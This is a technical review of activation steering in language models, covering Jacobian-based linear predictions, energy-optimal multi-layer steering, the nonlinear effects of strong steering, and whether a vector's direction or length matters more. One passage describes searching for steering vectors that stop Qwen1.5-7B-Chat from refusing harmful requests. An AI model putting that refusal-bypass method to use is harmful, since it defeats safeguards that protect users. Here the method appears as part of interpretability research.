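Nettasinghe and Joseph tested the predictions on ten two-class tasks, including review sentiment, yes-or-no questions, irony and hate speech. They used separate prompts to find the directions, compute the Jacobians and run the tests. In the tests, they ran the full model twice for each layer, once with 0.1v_k added and once with it subtracted, and divided the difference in score by 0.2.

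In GPT-2-large, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured gains, which equals 1 if both rank the layers in the same order, was 0.99 or 1.00 on every task shown. On some tasks the gain rose almost steadily towards the last layers, and on others it had a broad plateau in the middle and late layers, so no single layer is best for steering in general. Predictions got worse when random directions replaced the 31 chosen ones.

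These pushes are very small. If each entry of the residual stream had size 1, the stream's length in GPT-2-large would be about 36, so a push of 0.1 would be 0.3% of that length. Agreement stayed high for pushes from 0.01 to 0.5, but even a push of 0.5 would be only 1.4%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests relative sizes of up to 100%.

The gain curve can be computed without a surrogate, using one backward pass through the full model. This pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to the activation at every layer, and the dot product of that derivative with v_k is the exact gain in the limit of a very small steering vector. The surrogate is interesting because it needs only 32 dimensions to reproduce the curve.

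### Spreading a push over several layers

The gains also tell us how to divide a push between layers. Suppose that the push before block k has strength u_k. As long as the response is linear, the score changes by the sum of all the g_k u_k. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the *energy* of a set of pushes as the sum of the squared strengths, and the cheapest way to change the score by Δy is

u_k = Δy g_k / (g_1² + g_2² + … + g_L²)

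In the linear model, steering reaches a target output change Δy with the least energy (the sum of the squared steering strengths) when each layer's strength is proportional to its gain. For four layers with gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a target of Δy = 3, the best strengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with an energy of 0.30. Steering every layer equally, at a strength of 0.3, requires an energy of 0.36. Steering only the last layer requires 0.56, and steering only the first requires 9.

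In GPT-2-large, the schedule computed from the surrogate needed the least energy, or tied for least, on every task and for every target from 0.05 to 0.2. Pushing equally at all layers often needed two to five times as much. Pushing only at the last layer often needed about ten times as much, and pushing at a single early or random layer often needed even more.

This ranking must hold in any linear system, so the experiment mainly confirms that the full model still responds almost linearly when many small pushes act together. The definition of energy also ignores the length of the stream. If r_k is the stream's length at layer k and the goal is to keep each push small relative to that length, the best u_k is proportional to g_k r_k², which shifts more of the pushing to layers where the stream is long.

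### Whether larger models are more linear

The scaling claim is based on three models, all with the same 32 dimensions and the same push of 0.1. The Pearson correlation in the table measures how closely the predicted and measured gains fit a straight line.

| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (L) | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Width (n) | 768 | 1,024 | 1,280 |
| L/n | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
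| 32 dimensions as a share of width | 4.2% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.997 |

The improvement is real in these data, but "more linear" is probably the wrong description of it. The product of the full Jacobians gives the exact gain for a tiny push in any of the three models, however non-linear the model is. Subtracting the score for −0.1v_k from the score for +0.1v_k also cancels any quadratic effect, which would be the most obvious sign of curvature. The experiment mostly tests whether 32 shared directions capture the Jacobians well enough.

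GPT-2, the smallest model, has only 12 places where a perturbation can enter. If its Jacobians were the same for every prompt, the perturbations arriving at any layer would span at most 12 directions, and 32 well-chosen directions would be more than enough to capture them. Its poor correlation of 0.77 suggests that the Jacobians differ between prompts, so that part of each perturbation lies outside the shared directions. On this reading, GPT-2-large's Jacobians are more consistent across prompts, but the model is not necessarily less curved.

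Nettasinghe and Joseph tentatively offer a similar explanation. They suggest that greater width and redundancy make the Jacobians steadier and reduce the noise in estimating them, and that concept directions in larger models may also line up better with the few directions that dominate the response. They say their results do not prove this mechanism.

Random-network theory would not have predicted this trend. Fluctuations in a random network grow with the depth-to-width ratio L/n, which nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Greater width alone doesn't seem to explain the trend either. An effect that shrinks as 1/√n would fall by less than a quarter between these models, but the gap between the Spearman correlation and 1 fell from 0.23 to 0.005.

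Most of that fall happened between the medium and large models, so the evidence for a trend rests largely on one comparison. The average also hides differences between tasks. Some were already highly predictable in the smaller models, and others improved sharply only at the largest size. Eight tasks at 0.97 and two at zero would average 0.78, about the same as GPT-2's average.

The Spearman correlation is also a little kinder to deep models. A prediction that swapped every neighbouring pair of layers would score 0.958 with 12 layers and 0.995 with 36. This can explain only a small part of the trend, because GPT-2 scored far below 0.958. Neither correlation checks the size of the gains, and a surrogate that predicted half of every gain would score a perfect 1 on both. (In the best cases for GPT-2-large, the two curves almost coincide, so the size was right there.)

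All three models come from one 2019 family in which width and depth grow together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and a width of 1,600, would be an obvious next test, but it would be better to test models that vary width and depth separately.

Only a few directions carry most of a perturbation's effect through Llama 3.1 8B, which gives some independent reason to expect 32 dimensions to work in larger models. Fernando and Guitchounts traced this bottleneck to the part of each Jacobian that moves a perturbation out of one direction and into another, as in the earlier example of branches that respond to r and write along p. Removing that part while keeping the eigenvalues raised the number of directions from about 7 to 45. The same change raised the number roughly sixfold in trained versions of OLMo and Gemma, but barely changed it in untrained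 OLMo. The three trained models come from different developers and are similar in size, so comparing them can't show whether the bottleneck tightens with scale.

### Linear predictions in newer models

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measured how similar the Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B, a newer model than GPT-2, are from one prompt to the next. They computed 50 Jacobians at each layer and compared the output directions that each one stretches most, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity was about 0.8 in the early and late layers but lower in the middle ones, where people often steer. Even for prompts about the same concept, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers.

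They then used one fixed set of Jacobians to plan pushes at every layer. Their method extends the minimum-energy idea by balancing the size of the pushes against the distance from a target activation. It also measures the actual activation at each layer and uses it to correct the push. In Llama-3-8B, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.1%, compared with 0.7% for a controller that used the same feedback without the Jacobians. In Qwen2.5-32B, the two controllers were almost equal, at 0.2% and 0.3%. These results show that a fixed linear model is useful for control, but they don't show that it predicts the effect of a push accurately, because feedback can make up for a poor prediction.

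Another approach replaces all the later layers with a single matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which is the Jacobian of the last layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's, averaged over a thousand prompts. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens gives the direction that most raises that word's score on average. Its readouts were noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. One average matrix may be too crude to approximate so many layers, or the early layers may contain little that corresponds to a word the model could produce.

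In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) steered 19 models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters with these directions. They added each vector to most tokens halfway through the model's layers, scaled to the length of a typical activation. Relative to activation length, these vectors are hundreds of times larger than the ones used in GPT-2. In 18 of the models, the chosen word became the top prediction for at least 92% of the words tested.

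The researchers also predicted how steering towards one word would affect others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and the lens predicts a shift for each such pair. The predicted and measured shifts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70, against at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. This correlation ranks words instead of layers, so it is not comparable with the 0.995 for GPT-2-large. It suggests that a linear map can still get much of the ordering right when the push is far from small. It is weaker evidence about the size of the shifts, because a rank correlation ignores size.

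A linear map that reproduces a model's output exactly at one input may still predict poorly how the output changes when the input does. For example, freezing one factor of f(x) = x·x at 3 gives the map 3x, which is exact at x = 3. At x = 3.1 it gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61 and the ordinary derivative predicts 9.6. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a map of this kind, called a *detached Jacobian*, as a steering tool. A map computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" made models mention the bridge in unrelated text, but this result doesn't show whether the map predicts how the output responds to a small change in the input.

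### Finding steering vectors with a linear map

So far the steering vector was given and the linear map had to predict its effect. One can also turn the problem round and use the map to search for vectors that have a large effect. *Deep causal transcoding* does this by approximating about ten layers at once with a sum of simple terms:

change at the later layer ≈ Σ c_i σ(v_i · θ) w_i

Here θ is the vector added at the earlier layer. Each term depends on θ along one direction, v_i, and produces an output along another, w_i, with strength c_i. The function σ can be linear (x), quadratic (x²) or exponential (e^x − 1). The exponential form is nearly linear for small inputs, giving 0.105 at x = 0.1. At x = 1 and x = −1 it gives 1.72 and −0.63, so large inputs of opposite sign have effects of different sizes.

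The linear form amounts to finding the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. These directions are always perpendicular to each other, which is a problem if the model's features overlap. The other two forms can find overlapping directions.

A test searched for vectors that stop Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from refusing harmful requests. It used layers 10 to 20 and scored each vector by how much it favoured "Sure" over "Sorry" as the start of the answer. The exponential form gave the best vectors at every training-set size from 2 to 16 prompts, followed by the quadratic form. Surprisingly, a cruder linear version, which used the Jacobian of only 32 random combinations of the later activations, beat the full linear version and came fairly close to the exponential one.

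This result is consistent with the near-perfect predictions in GPT-2. The procedure deliberately makes θ long enough for the non-linear part of the response to matter, whereas the GPT-2 steering vectors were small enough to make that part negligible. The test also measures how well the method finds a good vector, not how well it predicts a given vector's effect. On the 64-layer Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, the exponential form gave similar results with the same ten layers, which suggests that deeper models don't require searching more layers. That evidence comes from reading a few outputs, without a comparison with the linear form at this size.

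A more recent method returns to the plain Jacobian. It finds the top directions for a pair of layers by power iteration, the procedure Farid used to measure the largest stretch in Pythia, and takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes. On questions about corrigibility, the resulting vectors steered Qwen3-14B about as well as vectors from a slower search through the full non-linear model. Both kinds changed the answers more than a difference-of-means vector did, but at high strength they more often left the model unable to give a clear answer.

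One of these vectors, found by searching 378 pairs of layers, made Qwen3-1.7B-Base work through simple arithmetic step by step instead of guessing. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 80% on problems like the one used to find the vector, but fell from 79% to 68% on hard word problems. In Qwen3-8B, the directions that the Jacobian stretched most were not always the ones that changed the output most, and some large changes in the output probabilities were little more than formatting changes. The linear map could shortlist promising vectors, but the steered model still had to be run to see what each one did.

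## What happens as steering is made stronger

A linear prediction uses only the slope of the response at α = 0. People usually steer models much more strongly than the GPT-2 experiments did, and over that wider range the response is not linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the shape of the response for every α in a simplified language model, then looked for the same shapes in eleven real models.

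### Steering as a reweighting of tokens

The simplified model has no layers. Each training text has its own freely trainable vector h, and multiplying h by a matrix W gives the next-token scores. The vocabulary splits into groups, one per concept, and each text contains tokens from only one group. A token is more likely after a text from its own group than after any other text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data.

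The steering vector is the usual difference of means. Because the scores are linear in h, adding αv raises the score of token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share. Here M(z) is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average after texts that do not. If p(z) is the unsteered probability, the steered one is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

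where the sum runs over all tokens. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest.

Suppose that the target is joy and that only two tokens belong to it. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 3 | 1% | 14% | 56% | 83% | 97% |
| "happy" | 2 | 4% | 20% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
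| All others | 0 | 95% | 66% | 13% | 1% | 0.003% |
| Joy in total | – | 5% | 34% | 87% | 99% | 99.997% |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, yet strong steering makes it rare. Its probability changes at the rate

p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M under the steered probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with a high M, so M̄ keeps rising. "Happy" gains until M̄ passes 2, which happens near α = 1.75, and loses from then on. Nearly every token has a peak of this kind. Only tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. Tokens outside the concept always peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it.

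The concept as a whole does keep rising, along an S-shaped curve. The logarithm of its odds grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If this gap were constant, the curve would be an exact logistic function. In the example the gap creeps up from 2.2 towards 3, which distorts the S slightly. An unrelated concept that contains none of the extreme tokens falls to a probability of zero, whether α goes to plus or minus infinity. (The paper's prose describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.)

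### Why the loss has no linear term

For a given text, steering changes the cross-entropy loss at the rate

(average M under the steered model) − (average M in the data)

In a perfectly trained model the two averages are equal at α = 0, so the slope there is zero. The first average then rises at a rate equal to the variance of M, which gives

increase in loss ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

averaged over texts. There is also a reason that doesn't require the algebra. No set of predictions has a lower average loss than the true probabilities, so a perfect model sits at the bottom of a valley, and every smooth path out of it starts flat.

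In the joy example, the increase is about 0.12α². This estimate is accurate to within 7% at α = 0.1, but at α = 1 the true increase is more than twice the estimate.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance depends on perfect training. If a model gives tokens with a high M slightly too little probability, the slope is negative and a small amount of steering lowers the loss. With a slope of −0.02 and a variance of 1, the best strength is 0.02 and the loss falls by 0.0002, which is too little to see on a plot. The slope can also be nonzero on text that differs from the training data. For example, a joy vector could easily improve predictions of cheerful letters.

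For models whose layers have biases, such as GPT-2, a weaker assumption is enough. Adding αv at every token has the same effect as changing a bias, so if training has reached a minimum, the average training loss has zero slope in α at α = 0, even if the model's predictions are imperfect. Llama 2 has no such biases, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

### The limit of very strong steering

In a pre-normalised transformer, the residual stream after the last block is

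h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered activation at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of everything that later blocks add. Because those blocks normalise their inputs, what they add cannot exceed some fixed bound, however large α becomes. Attention doesn't change this, because it only averages vectors computed from normalised inputs. As α grows, αv therefore outgrows the other two terms. The final normalisation N ignores overall length, and the scores approach

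W N(v) for α → +∞ and W N(−v) for α → −∞

Neither expression depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt's part, h + R, has length 100 and is perpendicular to a steering vector v of length 10. Then h + R and αv are equally long at α = 10, and h + R is a tenth as long as αv at α = 100. With RMS normalisation, N(−v) = −N(v), so extreme negative steering exactly reverses the ranking of tokens that extreme positive steering produces.

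The loss must then level off, since the model makes the same prediction for every text. The simplified model doesn't reproduce this because it has no normalisation. In the joy example, its loss would eventually rise by about 2.9 for every unit of α, without limit.

### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy, usually from 500 texts showing the concept and 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt. They added the vectors at every token.

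The probabilities of single tokens mostly changed as the theory predicts. Many rose and then fell, while a few came to dominate at high strength. At α = 200, the most likely tokens for evil included "horrifying" and "murderous". However, the plots show only tokens that were among the eight most likely at α = 200, so they provide little evidence about ordinary tokens. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M will dominate. This was right for steering at the last layer but generally wrong at intermediate layers, as expected, because the theory leaves out the later blocks.

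In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near zero steering strength and flat at high strength. This supports the shape of the α² law but does not test its coefficient, and a small linear term would be hard to see in such curves.

The predicted S-curve for whole concepts matched the experiments less well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as true more often than false. The curves were more erratic for early layers, Llama 2 and difficult concepts such as lying. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated, so the concept disappeared for a range of α.

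Another mismatch came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it. The original prompt accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a model that just repeated "murderous" could score near 100%.

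### Stable regions and activation plateaus

The simplified model's scores change in exact proportion to the steering strength α, and its curves bend only when the scores are converted to probabilities. Experiments from 2024 had already shown that a trained network's activations can respond much more abruptly.

In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested two predictions from a theory of how networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. In this theory, concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, so each active concept leaks a little into the others, and the network needs some way to suppress the leakage. If so, small disturbances to the activations should have almost no effect, and disturbances along meaningful directions should start to have an effect at smaller sizes than random ones. GPT-2 showed both patterns,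 with the difference between two real activations used as the meaningful direction.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters. They ran two prompts, recorded the last token's activations A and B after the first layer, and replaced A with

A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. At each value they measured how far the final activation had moved from its original position. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the output hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the residual stream contains large *stable regions* in which the output barely changes, and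 that similar prompts tend to share a region.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The curves were close to straight lines in untrained models. The jump became steeper as training went on and was steeper in larger models, although it stopped getting steeper earlier in training in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's feed-forward network switched on or off during an interpolation that seemed to cross only one boundary, so these boundaries are not the points where a single unit switches.

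The experiments mostly changed the activation after the first layer, whereas people usually steer near the middle of the model. In Qwen2-1.5B, changing it after layer 7 produced a smoother but still clear jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation Plateaus* that the flat stretches are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. Late steering may therefore produce smoother jumps than early steering.

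Janiak and colleagues reported similar results for several other families but named Gemma as an exception. A later test found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the later response crossed a threshold. They compared pure concept directions, such as gender and wealth, with mixtures of two. If only the size of a change mattered, after allowing for each direction's sensitivity, an even mixture would cross the threshold at the same size as a pure direction. The response would then depend on the sum of the squares of the mixture's two components, but they fitted the exponent instead of assuming it was 2.

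The median exponent was 2.3 for concept directions and 2.0 for random ones, a consistent but not large difference. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture must go about 5% further than a pure direction to have the same effect. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with those features. The true effect could therefore be stronger than measured if the concept vectors are imperfect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might come from general robustness, or from a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones, rather than from error correction for particular concepts.

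Steered activations may have stable regions of their own. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained steering shifts for 9 behaviours in 18 models, then varied their length and angle to see which changes preserved at least half of the effect. The shifts that produced a given behaviour formed connected regions instead of separate pockets. Behaviours with larger regions tended to be stronger at the centre (Spearman correlation 0.64 within models).

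### Accurate slopes and distant boundaries

GPT-2-large can respond almost linearly to small pushes even though trained models have sharp boundaries, because the two findings concern very different distances. The largest push in the GPT-2-large tests was about 1.4% of a typical activation length. If A and B are perpendicular and equally long, the midpoint between them is 71% of an activation length from A.

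A simple curve shows how little the slope reveals about a boundary. Let the response be

1 / (1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5)))

which rises from almost 0 to almost 1 and is steepest at t = 0.5. Its slope at t = 0 is 0.00091. Pushes of +0.01 and −0.01 would measure that slope to within 1%, so a linear prediction would look excellent. Extended to t = 1, the same line predicts a change of 0.00091, about 1,100 times too small.

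As models get larger, the effects of weak steering could become easier to predict while those of strong steering become harder. Linear surrogates predicted the effects of small pushes best in the largest GPT-2 model, and Janiak and colleagues found the steepest jumps in their largest models. A developer who tests a vector at low strength might measure the slope very accurately and still not foresee a change in behaviour at ten times that strength.

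The simplified model produces an S-shaped curve for a concept's probability without any jump in its activations, so a curve of that shape is not evidence of such a boundary. Plotting the scores against α would show where the bend comes from. A straight line would mean it comes from converting scores to probabilities, and a jump would mean it comes from the network itself.

### Changing the angle and changing the length

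Adding a steering vector turns the activation and usually lengthens it. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and η times as long, the activation turns by an angle of arctan η and its length grows by a factor of √(1 + η²).

| Relative size η | Angle turned | Cosine with the vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
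| 2 | 63° | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 79° | 0.98 | 5.10 |

Weak steering mostly changes the direction of the activation vector. Above about η = 1, stronger steering increasingly changes the vector's length instead, and normalisation removes that change from the input to later branches.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated changes in the direction of activations from changes in their length, using seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They steered for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at every token, three-quarters of the way through each model's layers. Simple classifiers could read these concepts almost as well from activations rescaled to the same length as from the originals, but did little better than chance when given only the length.

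Turning the activation while keeping its length fixed worked badly at high strength. Aparin and Gaintseva turned every activation to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, and found that lengthening the activations by 20% reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by a factor of about 1.8. Concept scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

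They suggest that a longer activation has room for both the concept and the rest of the context. The transformer's layout may be another reason. Each later branch adds its output to the full-length stream, so those additions have less weight when the stream is 20% longer. Reducing their weight should help if later blocks respond badly to an activation in an unusual direction. Measuring what those blocks add at each length would test this.

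Restoring activations to their original length after an ordinary fixed push made little difference, so the change in length does not fully explain the damage. A fixed push turns long activations less than short ones, whereas a fixed cosine gives every token the same alignment with the steering direction. The experiments covered only one layer per model and lengths from 90% to 120% of the original, so they don't provide a general rule for choosing the length.

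### Where capability loss begins

*How Far Can You Steer?* looked for the strongest usable steering in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours and both directions of steering, it chose the steering strength α that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three benchmarks by more than a set number of points. To be cautious, it applied this limit to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. It then fixed α and repeated the measurements on new questions.

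| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable α (of 56) | Cases that passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour on new questions, so almost all the failures were in preserving capability. Some of these failures may be noise. If steering changed 4% of 1,500 answers on a benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, the confidence interval would extend about 1 point in each direction. A harmless vector would then fail about half the time on that benchmark alone.

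Steering that passed the three benchmarks still weakened other abilities. At the strengths chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell by 10 points on average, though with only 64 questions the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and the rise in loss correlated with the vector's relative size (Spearman correlation 0.82).

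A 6.6% rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.064 in the loss. If the α² law held at these strengths, doubling every push would bring the rise in loss to 0.26 and the rise in perplexity to 29%, while a behaviour that responds in proportion to α would only double. Each further increase in strength would therefore raise the loss more for the same change in behaviour. The correlation shows that damage grows with strength, but it doesn't establish that damage grows as the square of strength.

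Free-form answers were less predictable than multiple-choice ones. A language model graded them from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which a linear response could not produce. The differences are small for a sample of 24 prompts per model, but they suggest that at these strengths general disruption outweighed the hallucination vector's intended effect.

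## Whether the direction or the size of a steering vector determines its effect

According to the width theory, a steering vector's effect depends mostly on its direction. At width 4,096, a fully aligned perturbation should move an output about 64 times as far as a random one of equal length. That ratio comes from a single layer of output weights, whereas a steering vector usually passes through many trained blocks. Several studies from 2026 help to check how much of the prediction holds in that case.

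### Replacing a vector with another of the same length

*How Far Can You Steer?* made this comparison for 109 steering settings in its four chat models. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by 12.4 percentage points on average. The study then tried three kinds of control, with 20 draws of each per setting:

- random vectors of the same length
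- vectors built from the same prompt pairs, with a coin toss deciding which prompt in each pair counted as positive
- random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did

All three controls had average effects near zero, but this doesn't establish that individual control vectors had little effect. A random vector is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the effects of twenty random vectors would average out near zero even if each were large. It is better to compare the steering vector with the strongest control draws, and in one such comparison it beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls in 72.5% of settings. Direction clearly matters, but these figures don't measure by what factor it changes the effect.

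In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied *function vectors*, which are meant to make a model perform a task such as translation. To build one, they found the attention heads that contributed most to the task and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 prompts with worked examples. They then added the vector to the model's activations on prompts whose examples had wrong answers, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the right answer.

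They chose one setting per model in which steering worked well: putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. A value of 1 in the table is the effect of copying in the last token's activations from a correct prompt at every later layer.

| Added vector, all of equal length within a model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
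| Function vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| This prompt's own change from wrong to correct examples | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average of such changes over other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| One random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the intended direction had a large effect. In Qwen, three other directions did about as well as the intended one, given the wide confidence intervals, and only the random one did clearly worse. The width theory can account for Qwen's pattern, because vectors built from activations should interact with trained weights more than random ones do. It doesn't explain why one task's vector should work and another's fail. The task, layer and strength also differed between the two models, so the contrast may not reflect a general difference between them.

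Size also mattered, because a vector that points in the right direction can still be too short to change an answer. The function vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations for correct and wrong examples. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that size, the effects fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. If the effects were proportional to length, they would have fallen to 0.007 and 0.03, so the drop is unsurprising.

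### Predicting steering from the output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to predict whether a vector would work before adding it. The method takes the activation at some layer, skips all the later blocks and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix. A concept's *linear accessibility* at that layer is the share of prompts for which the correct next word then gets the highest score.

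Billa wrote prompts for 25 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for prompts with one answer and those for prompts with the other. Billa measured its effect as the rise in the target word's probability. Concepts with higher peak accessibility tended to have larger maximum effects, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had 23 or 24 usable concepts.

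Part of the correlation comes from concepts that couldn't be decoded with the output matrix and on which steering had almost no effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. It was still 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models, though with only 10 to 14 concepts per model.

Depth could also explain the relationship, since accessibility and steering effects both rise towards the last layers. Billa tested this with five broader sets of prompts, including arithmetic and geography, at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The pooled correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after controlling for layer number, so depth explains only part of the relationship.

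Billa added random vectors 1% as long as the activation and measured how far the output scores moved per unit of noise. Steering worked worst at the layers that amplified noise most (correlation −0.71). If only the size of a steering vector mattered, steering should have worked well at those layers. However, Billa did not control for depth. Noise added early passes through more blocks and enters where the residual stream usually has a smaller norm, so early layers might amplify noise more for reasons unrelated to steering.

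Billa also compared five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, mean accessibility rose from 0.055 to 0.118 and the number of concepts above 0.1 rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Both had nearly or completely levelled off by 2.8 billion parameters. The mean steering effect was about 3.4 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, but the second-smallest model responded as strongly as the largest (the effects were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037 in order of model size). The vectors' lengths weren't matched across models, so the increase doesn't show how the effect of a vector of fixed relative size depends on width.

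Accessibility is a narrow kind of alignment because it ignores the later blocks. It works well for single words. A vector from London to Paris redirected Gemma-2-2B's completions at layer 22 but did nothing at layer 13, where accessibility was zero. But for behaviours such as sycophancy, *How Far Can You Steer?* got its best results 35% to 52% of the way through the layers in three of its four models. At those depths, later blocks presumably turn a direction that the output matrix can't decode into one that it can.

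Steering can fail at a layer even when the activations there contain the relevant information. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier could identify the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

### What a vector's length measures

Among ten examples in Gemma-2-2B, Billa's vectors ranged in length from 2.4 to 149. Rank correlations calculated from the published figures for those ten are 0.68 between length and steering effect and 0.55 between accessibility and steering effect. Ten examples are too few to separate the influence of length from that of accessibility, but length could partly explain why accessibility predicts steering effect. Length correlated even more strongly with side effects, at 0.96 with the disturbance to unrelated prompts across 27 concepts.

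When a steering vector is an average of the activation differences within many prompt pairs, its length depends partly on how well those differences agree in direction, so a long vector can be a sign of agreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the differences within individual pairs had similar lengths in every dataset, while the lengths of their averages varied widely. For example, if the individual differences have length 1, the mean of many of them has length 0.5 when their average cosine with one another is 0.25, and length 0.2 when it is 0.04.

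This agreement predicts steering fairly well. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models on 38 datasets. They divided the vector's squared length by the spread of the activations within each class. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how fast the score rose as steering got stronger. The average cosine between the vector and the individual differences, which does not depend on the vector's length, predicted this rate nearly as well. In artificial data with a known concept direction, both measures closely tracked how well the averaged vector recovered that direction.

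*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the raw length of the difference vector and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The vector may be long simply because the activations vary a lot, which would explain why dividing its length by their spread helps.

### Adding a perpendicular vector

If direction matters so much, it would be surprising for very different directions to steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. If the Jacobian J from the steered layer to the output sends some vector v₀ to zero, then

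J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The algebra is correct, and the question is how much of a real model's activation space behaves like v₀.

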